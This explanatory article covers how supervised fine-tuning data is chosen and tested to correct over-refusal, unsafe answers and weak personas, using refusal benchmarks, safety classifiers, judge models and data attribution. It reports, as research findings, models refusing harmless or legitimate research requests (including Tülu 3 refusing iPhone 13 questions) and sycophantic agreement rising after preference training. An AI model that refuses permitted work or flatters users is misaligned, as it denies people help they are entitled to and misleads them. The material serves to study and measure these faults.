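# Choosing supervised fine-tuning data to correct specific failures in language models

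## How training examples shape a chat model's behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a language model on prompts paired with responses, so that it learns to produce similar responses. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to correct faults in a model's behaviour. When a chat model refuses harmless questions, gives dangerous answers or has a dull or inconsistent character, developers commonly write new examples aimed at the fault and train the model again. This practice assumes that they can tell from the kind of fault which kind of example will correct it. That assumption needs empirical testing, and whether it holds depends a good deal on how a chat model gets its behaviour.

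### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This makes it good at continuing documents, but it is not yet an assistant. Google explains in its guidance for developers who adapt its open Gemma models that a pretrained model treats the prompt as the beginning of a text to continue, while an instruction-tuned model treats it as instructions to carry out.

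Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because its makers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the full training run for the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took roughly 47 of those days, and the training that turns the model into an assistant took nine.

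Those nine days cover three stages. SFT comes first, on about 2.25 million prompts with responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows, on prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO works directly on these pairs (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), so it does not need the separate reward model that earlier preference training required. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last. The model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is a program that checks the answer for mathematics, and a second language model, called a judge model, for open-ended chat.

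System prompts and safety classifiers also affect what a user sees, though neither is a stage of training. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, such as an instruction to be brief or to play a character. Google regards it as a weaker control than tuning and easier for hostile users to get around. A safety classifier is a separate system that blocks or reroutes requests or outputs, whatever the main model would have done.

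A classifier's decisions are easy to mistake for the model's own. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions, using a classifier to send them to a less capable model, Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Someone whose question about a lab result was diverted could fairly have complained of excessive caution, but training Fable 5 on new examples would not have fixed the problem. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks also cover memory, files and search results, so the trigger may not be in the question itself.

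### What the SFT loss rewards

SFT changes the model so as to lower a number, the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response made up of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so the loss is lower when the model assigns the demonstrated response a higher probability. Training averages the loss over all the examples. The sum includes only response tokens. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to write the answer rather than reconstruct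 the question.

Suppose the demonstrated reply to a gardening question begins with the word "Pull", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.05. The loss on that token is then about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7, and at 0.95 it is about 0.05.

The loss rewards putting all the probability on the exact token that the demonstrator wrote. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that this treats every token in the data as the one correct choice, although most prompts have many good answers. They also give the size of the correction. For each candidate token, the gradient on the model's score is the probability the model gives that token minus its target, which is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all the others. So the lower the probability the model gives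 an example, the more that example changes it, and one it would have produced anyway has little effect.

The loss formula does not refer to safety, helpfulness or character. Training makes the tokens of a refusal, a recipe or a joke more likely in the same way. If the model learns something more general from a refusal, such as the policy behind it, that is because the policy helps predict tokens across the whole training set. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that imitation can teach what people can demonstrate but not what they can only judge, and that the model does not learn why a demonstration was good. This is probably too strong as a general rule, since fine-tuned models clearly do apply lessons to prompts they never saw. But the loss does not specify which lessons the model learns, and this causes much of the trouble with corrective data.

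RL instead maximises the expected reward of responses that the model itself samples (*Select and Improve*, 2026), so the developer supplies prompts and a scoring rule but no target text. The choice of objective can matter in practice. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on responses from a strong outside model, Qwen3 32B, made their SFT model worse. Olmo 3 improved when they paired Qwen3 32B's responses with poorer ones from a much smaller model and used the pairs for DPO.

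### Three failures and the examples prescribed for them

Excessive refusal means refusing a harmless request. For example, a user asks how to kill weeds, and the model replies that it cannot help with killing. An unsafe answer is the opposite mistake, as when a user asks for a guide to breaking into a house and the model gives numbered steps.

The remaining failure concerns persona, meaning the stable character, tone and values that a model shows as an assistant. Suppose a developer wants a sarcastic quiz companion. The model may be bland, answering "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France, which is correct but could have come from any assistant. Or its character may shift, so that it is sarcastic about Paris but then answers a question about the Moon like an encyclopedia. This failure is harder to pin down than the other two because the model didn't get any single decision wrong.

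The usual fix for unsafe answers is to train on refusal examples, which pair a harmful prompt with a response that declines it. In an example on Google's page, the user asks for a Python script that will text an offer of fentanyl to 250,000 phone numbers in Cincinnati, and the response declines and explains why. Producing such pairs is now routine enough to automate. IBM's *Safety Refusal* documents a pipeline in which one model generates the pairs and a second checks their safety, with output ready for SFT.

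To correct excessive refusal, developers use boundary examples, which are prompts close to the line between harmful and harmless, each paired with the correct response. Most are harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, such as the weeds question with advice on weeding. A boundary pair consists of two prompts on the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. For example, one prompt could ask for help getting into a stranger's house, and the other could come from someone locked out of their own.

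These examples might work because of their effect on the training loss. If every training prompt that contains "kill" or "break into" has a refusal attached, a model can lower its loss equally well by recognising bad intent or by recognising the words. A prompt that contains "kill" and has a helpful answer separates the two rules, because the word rule now predicts the wrong tokens. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) refers to learning the word rule as lexical overfitting.

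The recommended fix for a weak persona is to add style demonstrations, which are examples meant to show the assistant's character and way of speaking rather than its knowledge. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* contains a small set of these for Marv, a chatbot that is factual but sarcastic. In each, Marv first gives a plain answer, the user asks for more sarcasm, and Marv gives a sarcastic answer, such as "Paris, as if everyone doesn't know that already." The plain answer has a weight of 0 and the sarcastic one a weight of 1. This applies the masking described above to part of the assistant's own text, so the plain answer remains in the context but only the sarcastic tokens count towards the loss.

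### Where the customary matching comes from

| Failure | Examples customarily added |
|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | Refusal examples |
| Excessive refusal | Boundary examples |
| Bland or shifting persona | Style demonstrations |

The developer guides contain most of the information in this table, but not the table itself. The general rule behind it is OpenAI's advice to collect examples that target the remaining problems and show the model directly how to handle them correctly.

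The first row is close to the normal practice Google describes, in which SFT for safety typically uses adversarial queries with safe responses. Google's "adversarial" includes well-meant queries that could accidentally make an application go wrong. On the same page, Google asks for examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour so that the model can learn the difference, which is already a step towards using boundary pairs.

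Support for the second row is less direct. OpenAI warns that if 60% of the responses in the training data say "I cannot answer this" when only 5% should in use, the model will probably refuse too often. This advice is about proportions, and a developer could follow it by deleting refusals without writing any look-alikes. Look-alikes are easier to find in research datasets. WildJailbreak, a safety-training set of over 262,000 examples, includes harmless prompts in both plain and adversarial form. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), the plain ones were included specifically to limit over-refusal. About 40,000 prompts in Olmo 3's SFT data come from WildJailbreak.

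OpenAI's documents differ on the third row. *Supervised fine-tuning* says that SFT produces a model that more reliably generates the desired style and content. *Model optimization* lists SFT for jobs such as classification, fixed formats and failures to follow instructions, but lists DPO for chat messages "with the right tone and style". A further OpenAI guide combines the two methods, with SFT on preferred responses first and DPO afterwards. Training data can also cover these failures unevenly. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model has almost 90,000 safety prompts, about 4% of the total, and 290 prompts about the model's identity.

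The guides also recommend removing examples, a remedy the table leaves out. If a model promises to schedule a meeting when it can't, OpenAI suggests looking for existing examples that taught it to make such promises. Ettinger and colleagues similarly filtered out responses that mentioned other developers' models, and they thought the model behaved better after they reduced the number of examples on irrelevant topics such as excessive greetings.

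Some of this advice is becoming outdated. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. The general approach does not depend on the platform, so developers of open models can still follow it.

### What each row assumes

Each row of the table is a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that the training data causes the behaviour, or at least that new data can correct it. The second is that the correction does not break something else.

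The evidence on how SFT shapes behaviour differs between model families. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only Gemini's SFT after pretraining. The two sets scored similarly, including on over-refusal (the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses) and on unsafe responses to harmful prompts. If this result holds, SFT data is a sensible place to look when Gemini misbehaves. The researchers had not expected the result and do not extend it to other families. The comparison also does not separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining.

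Olmo 3 looks quite different. The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after the first round of RL. A much longer RL run then raised it to 83.6. The RL prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. They have no safety category, though the chat logs may well include some risky requests. A developer who responded to the score of 64.8 by writing refusals might have got a similar gain, but the model's largest recorded improvement came without any such effort.

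Training stages after SFT can also introduce failures. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, where a model goes along with a user who is wrong, more than doubled at the DPO stage and that the increase persisted through RL. Searching the SFT examples would not have revealed the source of that increase. SFT might still be able to correct the behaviour even though it did not cause the increase, but it is unclear from the table whether it refers to causing behaviours or correcting them.

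The best-known side effect comes from correcting unsafe answers, the failure in the first row. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned small open models on the result. A few hundred safety examples made the models substantially safer, but too many made them refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, which is the failure in the second row. Style demonstrations can also have side effects. In OpenAI's example, a model meant to compliment users on their personal traits may learn to make things up if the training responses praise traits that appear nowhere in the conversation.

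OpenAI and Google both acknowledge that fine-tuning may not work. OpenAI tells developers to build their tests before they fine-tune, start with 50 well-made demonstrations, and rethink the task or the prompt if those have no effect. Google warns that over-tuning can weaken a model's other abilities. If a model responds poorly to further safety tuning, Google advises developers to enforce their policies with separate safeguards instead.

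## Measuring refusals and unsafe answers

OpenAI wants developers to build tests before they fine-tune. These tests have to cover both refusals and unsafe answers, because user complaints are mostly about refusals. Users complain when a model won't tell them how to kill weeds, but someone who asked for a burglary guide and got one has no reason to complain. The developer therefore starts with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, samples the model's responses and grades them. After computing an error rate for each set, the developer checks which part of the system produced the errors and sorts the model's own failures into groups that someone can write examples for.

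### Two error rates

The two rates have different denominators:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts that the model refuses}}{\text{harmless prompts tested}}$$

$$\text{unsafe-response rate} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts that draw a policy-breaking response}}{\text{harmful prompts tested}}$$

A model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, so careful testers sample each prompt more than once and count responses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test built on requests from biology research, took five responses to every prompt, using the same system prompt throughout.

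The second formula counts only responses that breach the policy, not every failure to refuse. A response that explains why a request is dangerous but omits the usable details is safe, even though it isn't a refusal. Clinical subjects have their own, finer grading scales, and persona failures need different tests.

Both rates matter because models with the same overall accuracy can need different training data. Suppose two models are each tested on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts. Model A refuses 90 harmless prompts and answers 10 harmful ones unsafely, while Model B refuses 10 harmless prompts and answers 90 harmful ones unsafely. Each makes 100 errors in 2,000 prompts, so both have an accuracy of 95%. The usual remedy for Model A is training on helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For Model B it is training on refusals of harmful prompts, and swapping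 the two datasets would make both models worse.

In real traffic, far less than half of requests are harmful. Suppose each model receives a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Model A then wrongly refuses about 89,900 requests and gives 10 unsafe answers, while Model B wrongly refuses about 10,000 and gives 90 unsafe answers. Even Model B, whose main fault is unsafe answers, wrongly refuses more than 100 requests for every unsafe answer it gives. A developer who went by the number of affected users would work on over-refusal in both cases. That could be a serious mistake if some of the 90 unsafe answers help someone hurt people, and counting users can't show how much weight those answers deserve.

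The example also wrongly assumes that everyday requests are as tricky as test prompts. If only 2% of harmless traffic resembles the test set and the models handle the rest correctly, Model A's wrongful refusals fall to about 1,800 a day and Model B's to about 200. Calculating daily wrongful refusals from a benchmark score therefore requires an estimate of how common such prompts are.

### How the test prompts are made

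XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, was the first test devoted to over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, worded to resemble unsafe requests. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, so a model that answers everything can't pass. The set is small enough for people to read in full, but this also makes the measured rates imprecise. If a model refuses 12 of the 250 safe prompts, its refusal rate is 4.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%, so an improvement of one or two points would be hard to tell from chance.

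OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts, also in ten categories. According to Weidener and colleagues, the OR-Bench paper tested 32 models from eight families and found that the safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. With that many prompts, sampling error is close to zero, but there are too many labels to check by hand.

Benchmarks of harmful requests try to cover many kinds of harm. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe prompts in 44 fine-grained categories, and the BeaverTails evaluation set has 700 prompts in 14 categories. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, combined both with XSTest's unsafe prompts and 500 more from BeaverTails. To find the extra 500, they had GPT-4o classify prompts by the user's intent as innocuous, dual-use or harmful. They checked 100 of its decisions by hand and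 agreed with 78.

Their results also depended on the benchmark. After they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, it gave fewer harmful responses than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on the BeaverTails prompts selected for harmful intent. The two tests support opposite conclusions about whether the training damaged safety, and a developer who ran only one of them would have missed the conflict.

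RefusalBench controls the comparison more tightly. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, and only the protein changes within each group. One group asks for a binder, a protein designed to attach tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version, where the work could serve research or harm. If a model refuses only the dual-use version, the difference must come from the target. A separate set of 15 prompts asks openly for something harmful. Three of the 19 models tested each refused only once in 75 attempts at these prompts.

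### Scores for recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) has both rates for several models. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic gives the share of harmful prompts on which the model did not assist the harm, and the unsafe-response rate is 100% minus that share.

| Model | Unsafe responses, API | Over-refusal, API | Unsafe responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
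|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29% | 0.40% | 1.71% | 0.91% |

The API tests had no system prompt, and the claude.ai tests used the one from Anthropic's consumer app. The system prompt halved Fable 5's unsafe responses and raised its over-refusal rate from about one request in 10,000 to one in 200, with no change to the model's parameters. Anyone comparing two models needs to use the same system prompt for both, or they may attribute the system prompt's effect to the training data.

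These rates also cover only single questions. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 99.34% of the time over the API. In longer conversations on the same subject, with a second model playing the user, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 58% of cases (±14 points). Adding the claude.ai system prompt raised that to 96%.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5, a later model, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But RefusalBench, run in May 2026, found that some models refuse many benign prompts in research biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of them and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 3.8%. An average over 16 policy areas can be close to zero even if people in one profession find the model unusable.

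### Partial refusals and rankings

Counting refusals requires classifying every response as a refusal or not, but many responses don't fit clearly into either category. Weidener and colleagues sort responses into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. In partial compliance, the model does the task but hedges and leaves out something substantial. In an indirect refusal, the model changes the subject or substitutes a narrower task.

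Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview strictly refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts, complied partially with 64.3%, and complied fully with only 16.2%, so the strict refusal rate alone can make it look more permissive than it is. DeepSeek R1 never strictly refused a dual-use prompt, but 36.2% of its responses were partial. Across all models and tiers, the refusal rate is 30.2% on the strict count and 47.3% if hedged and empty responses are included.

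RefusalBench defines even its strict count in two ways. The methods section defines it as direct refusals plus non-responses, while the results use direct plus indirect refusals. For GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts, the published figure is 42.1%, but the definition in the methods section would give 31.0%. Anthropic uses another definition in its test of political even-handedness. Many of the refusals it recorded for Fable 5 are cases where the model wrote a short outline and some counterarguments instead of the one-sided essay the user wanted. RefusalBench would probably class these as partial compliance.

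Counting partial compliance as refusal hardly changes the order of the models. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.997, where 1 would mean they were identical. But the distinction between partial compliance and refusal matters a good deal for choosing training data, because a model that hedges too much needs better answers to imitate, and deleting flat refusals from its data may have no effect. Not all hedging is due to caution. Of the 540 partial responses that the low-refusal, high-hedging models gave to dual-use prompts, only 32.4% cited a safety concern.

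What does change the ranking is asking whether a model refuses the right prompts. For this, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's $J$, the refusal rate on prompts that the model should refuse minus the refusal rate on prompts that it should answer:

$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{dual-use}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{benign})$$

$J$ is 0 for a model that refuses every prompt and for one that refuses none. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all prompts, more than any other model, but its $J$ is 0.038 because it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 has the highest $J$, 0.787, though it ranks seventh by refusal rate.

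This is a better measure than the raw refusal rate, but it assumes that models should refuse the dual-use prompts, which is debatable. Those prompts have a legitimate research purpose, and a protein that binds a toxin might well be the start of a treatment. If a developer's policy permits such work, a high $J$ means the model is refusing prompts it should answer. When the 15 openly harmful prompts are used as the ones to refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922, close to Grok's 0.970. $J$ also doesn't show which correction a model needs. The invented Models A and B need different corrections, but both have a $J$ of 0.90 if every safe response to a harmful prompt is a refusal.

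### When the judge is wrong

Most of these grades come from other models, which also make mistakes. For example, a judge model can mark gibberish as unsafe even though it wouldn't help anyone commit a crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on tasks including ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions where the correct output is a single letter. Some of the tuned models then answered safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels responses as safe or unsafe, marked many of these answers unsafe.

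For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the measured rate of harmful responses rose from 6.80% before the ARC training to 35.76% after it. The actual fault was that the model could no longer write sentences, but a developer who relied on that figure alone would add refusals to the training mix.

Scoring can also err in the opposite direction. RefusalBench counts an empty response to any of its 15 openly harmful prompts as a refusal, so a model that returned nothing would get a perfect score on them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of responses alongside their safety. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and a high value is a rough sign of incoherence. Reading fifty of the responses would also have revealed the single letters.

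Judges can also disagree because they measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both Llama Guard and SORRY-Bench's own judge to grade models tuned on general instructions. SORRY-Bench's judge decides whether the model complied, and it generally counted more failures than Llama Guard because a model can engage with a harmful prompt and still give a safe answer. For the smallest Llama model, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell.

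Simple methods do quite well on clear cases. Weidener and colleagues compared a program that looks for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters with a panel of three judge models. The two agreed on 97.3% of 150 responses, and the four disagreements were all hedged refusals that the program missed. But a judge's errors matter more when failures are rare. If a model refuses 0.5% of harmless prompts and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 100, the measured refusal rate is about 1.5%, and most of the flagged answers are not refusals.

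### Refusals that come from a safety classifier

A response can be a real refusal, correctly graded, and still have nothing to do with the model. Let $c$ be the share of harmless requests that a safety classifier blocks, and $r$ the share of the remaining requests that the model itself refuses. The share that users experience as refused is

$$R = c + (1 - c)\,r$$

Suppose the classifier blocks 20% of requests and the model refuses 5% of the rest. Users then see 24% refused. SFT on boundary examples can reduce $r$, but even if it eliminated the model's refusals, users would still see 20% refused, because SFT doesn't change the classifier. A classifier that reads responses might block slightly fewer if the model wrote differently, but its rules would be the same.

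Claude Fable 5 is a clear example of a large $c$. On Anthropic's general test prompts, its over-refusal rate was 0.01% with the classifiers switched on. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures can both be right because the classifiers target a few technical fields that a broad set of policy prompts may barely cover, and because users of the app still get an answer from an Opus model when their requests are diverted.

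The new training data in Anthropic's August 2026 update to the biology safeguards was for the classifier. The company consulted internal and external experts on which benign uses to exempt, and confirmed that the retrained classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although its safeguards still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

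The two sources are fairly easy to tell apart when the system keeps records. By default, Anthropic's API blocks the request and returns a structured reason, while the apps switch models and notify the user. A test program that saves only the text of the response can miss the block or the switch. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry. Vals AI published two scores, one that included the substitute model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

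Without such records, a tester has to rely on indirect signs. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Claude models cited safety policy, which suggests a few fixed templates. They also tried four other system prompts on some of the models. Claude's refusal rate for borderline and dual-use prompts stayed at 100% with all four, while the rates for models from other companies changed by 27 to 87 percentage points. A model that evaluated each request would probably respond to a change in its instructions.

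In RefusalBench, refusals of benign prompts rose from 32.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. Weidener and colleagues attribute Claude's high refusal rates to the whole access path, including filters, and their data can't separate the model's share. The rise is consistent with too many refusals in the training mix, but the filters may also have contributed. Running the same parameters with and without the filters would give the strongest evidence, but people outside the company can do that only with open models.

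### Grouping the failures that remain

After excluding the cases that the classifier blocked, the developer may still have several hundred failures and not know what they have in common. Labels such as "law" or "violence" show which topics a model does badly on, but not what it gets wrong. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from rubrics, which are lists of separate requirements that a good answer must meet. A legal rubric might have one item requiring the answer to cite the controlling statute and another requiring it to apply an exception correctly.

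CRAFT first pairs every prompt with each of its criteria, and a language model writes a short description of the ability that each criterion tests. An algorithm groups similar descriptions, and a language model merges the groups into broader ones until they form a tree. For 1,161 finance and legal prompts, this produced 20,443 pairs in a six-level tree. The model under study then answers all the prompts, and a judge model marks each criterion as passed or failed. Each group's score is the pass rate of the criteria beneath it in the tree.

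CRAFT searches down from the top of the tree for weak groups, which have more than 30 criteria and a very low pass rate. It relaxes the threshold until it has enough groups. Choosing a group rules out the groups above and below it, so the same weakness doesn't count twice. For each chosen group, a generator writes 40 new prompts, guided by the group's description, some of its members and its neighbours in the tree. A stronger model writes the responses, and CRAFT then runs SFT on about 1,000 examples.

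Gupta and colleagues compared this with EvalTree, which builds its tree from whole prompts, and with generation from randomly chosen prompts. All three methods used the same number of examples and the same training settings. The scores are averages over six finance benchmarks and seven legal ones that were not used in the diagnosis.

| Model | Finance: random | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT | Legal: random | Legal: EvalTree | Legal: CRAFT |
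|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT has the best average in seven of the eight comparisons. Its gains in finance for Qwen3-4B and Llama are five points or more, which is large enough to take seriously. Several other gains are only about one point, and the reported error margins cover repeated sampling from a trained model but not the variation from retraining. CRAFT's average for Qwen3-4B on the legal benchmarks is 53.0 in the main comparison and 50.4 in a later experiment on how to choose groups, a difference larger than CRAFT's lead over EvalTree.

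The tests concern professional skill, and applying CRAFT to refusals would need some care. A flat refusal fails nearly every criterion in a rubric. If a model refuses a tax question, CRAFT would record failures in citing statutes, applying exceptions and doing arithmetic, and might generate lessons in all of them even if the model could have answered correctly. A developer would have to separate the refusals first and write criteria suited to them, such as whether the response takes into account a stated legitimate purpose.

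Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, need only a score for each prompt, and a mark for refused or answered would do. Their method also builds a tree, but a group earns its place by how models behave on it. At each step, a language model reads the prompts and reference answers, without seeing any of the tested models' responses, and proposes several ways to divide them. When there is just one model to diagnose, TIDE favours the division that most reduces the variance $V$ of its scores within the groups:

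$$\text{gain} = V(S) - \sum_k w_k V(S_k)$$

Here $S$ is the set of prompts, $S_k$ is one of the groups and $w_k$ is that group's share of the prompts. Suppose a model refuses half of 100 harmless prompts, which gives a variance of 0.25. If the prompts are divided by topic and the model refuses half in each topic, the gain is zero. Dividing them into 50 that contain a violent verb and 50 that don't might give refusal rates of 90% and 10%. The variance within each group is then 0.09 and the gain is 0.16, so TIDE would divide the prompts by verb rather than by topic. A penalty for uneven group sizes stops it from splitting off a handful of unusual prompts.

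Chen and colleagues show that models with similar overall scores can differ widely on one kind of question. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ by 0.7 points on DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, but GPT-5.4 scores 41.2 points lower on questions with large numbers. A similar tree for refusals could help decide which look-alike prompts to write first. It would describe only the prompts that the model handles badly, and tracing those failures to particular training examples requires data attribution.

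## Finding out whether the training data causes the failure

Sometimes a keyword search is enough to trace a failure to its source. Tülu 3, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched the model's SFT data for the phone's name and found several examples in which the response declined to give technical details. These examples were apparently meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13.

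Most failures have no obvious term to search for in the training data. A developer could measure how much one example contributes to a behaviour by leaving it out, retraining the model and seeing what changed, but doing this for every example would take too much compute. Data attribution methods instead give each example a score that estimates its contribution. The developer then removes the highest-scoring examples, retrains once and measures the behaviour again. A fair test also needs a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random, because training on less data can weaken a behaviour whichever examples are missing.

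### Four ways to score training examples

Suppose a model keeps telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and the developer wants to know which examples taught it to. The simplest method is to have a judge model read every training example and score it against a description of the behaviour. This method finds only influences that are visible in the text.

A linear probe uses the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes text. The developer generates some responses that strongly show the behaviour and some that clearly lack it, records the activations for each, and fits a simple classifier that finds the direction $w$ separating the two groups. The score of a training example $x$ is

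$$s(x) = \hat{w}^\top (h(x) - \mu)$$

where $h(x)$ is the example's average activation, $\mu$ is the average over the training set and $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. A high score means that the example resembles the behaviour internally, which is not the same as having caused it.

The activation-difference method compares the model before and after training. The developer runs both versions on prompts that bring out the behaviour and averages the change in activations. The developer then measures the same change for each training example and scores the example by how closely its change lines up with the average.

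Influence functions come closest to asking what would happen without the example. Let $f$ measure the behaviour, for instance as the average log-probability per token that the model gives to responses showing it. The influence of an example $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

Training on $z$ pushes the parameters in the direction $-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$, and $\nabla_\theta f$ is the direction that most increases the behaviour. The score is positive when these directions roughly agree. The Hessian $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current parameters, so its inverse adjusts for how much each change would raise the loss on the rest of the data.

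With $N$ training examples, removing $z$ should change $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$. If 2,500 out of 25,000 examples each have a score of 2, removing them all should lower $f$ by 0.2, which cuts the probability of a typical token by about 18%. This estimate adds the individual effects, which assumes that removing one example doesn't change the influence of another.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can invert it exactly for a large model. EK-FAC approximates it by treating the layers as independent and building each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They warn that influence functions describe small changes around the trained parameters and match real retraining poorly.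 In their pretrained models, influence was also spread over many training sequences, so deleting a few may not correct a failure.

A high score can also be misleading. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that an example may score highly because it shares a feature with the test prompt that merely tends to accompany the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that standard influence functions gave high scores to examples with similar syntax, while a method built on the model's internal concepts found examples closer in meaning. *Where do LLM values come from* observes that every behaviour has a most influential example, whether or not that example explains much. Only retraining can show whether a high-scoring example causes the behaviour.

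### The Olmo 3 filtering experiment

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) tests all four methods on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Rosser and Lee started from the mid-trained model, which had been trained on a smaller, more selective mix of text after the main pretraining run but had not yet gone through SFT. To save money, they used a 1% sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning version, about 25,000 examples, and trained with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

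They chose seven behaviours that were more common after SFT:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

Rosser and Lee tested each behaviour with its own set of 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. For each behaviour and attribution method, they removed the top-scoring 10% of examples, retrained from the mid-trained model and ran the test again. They then did the same with the top 25%.

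Removing the examples that the judge model or the probe had picked out reduced refusal. For the other six behaviours, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal. For example, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before, even after 2,500 examples chosen for this behaviour were removed. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, had combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

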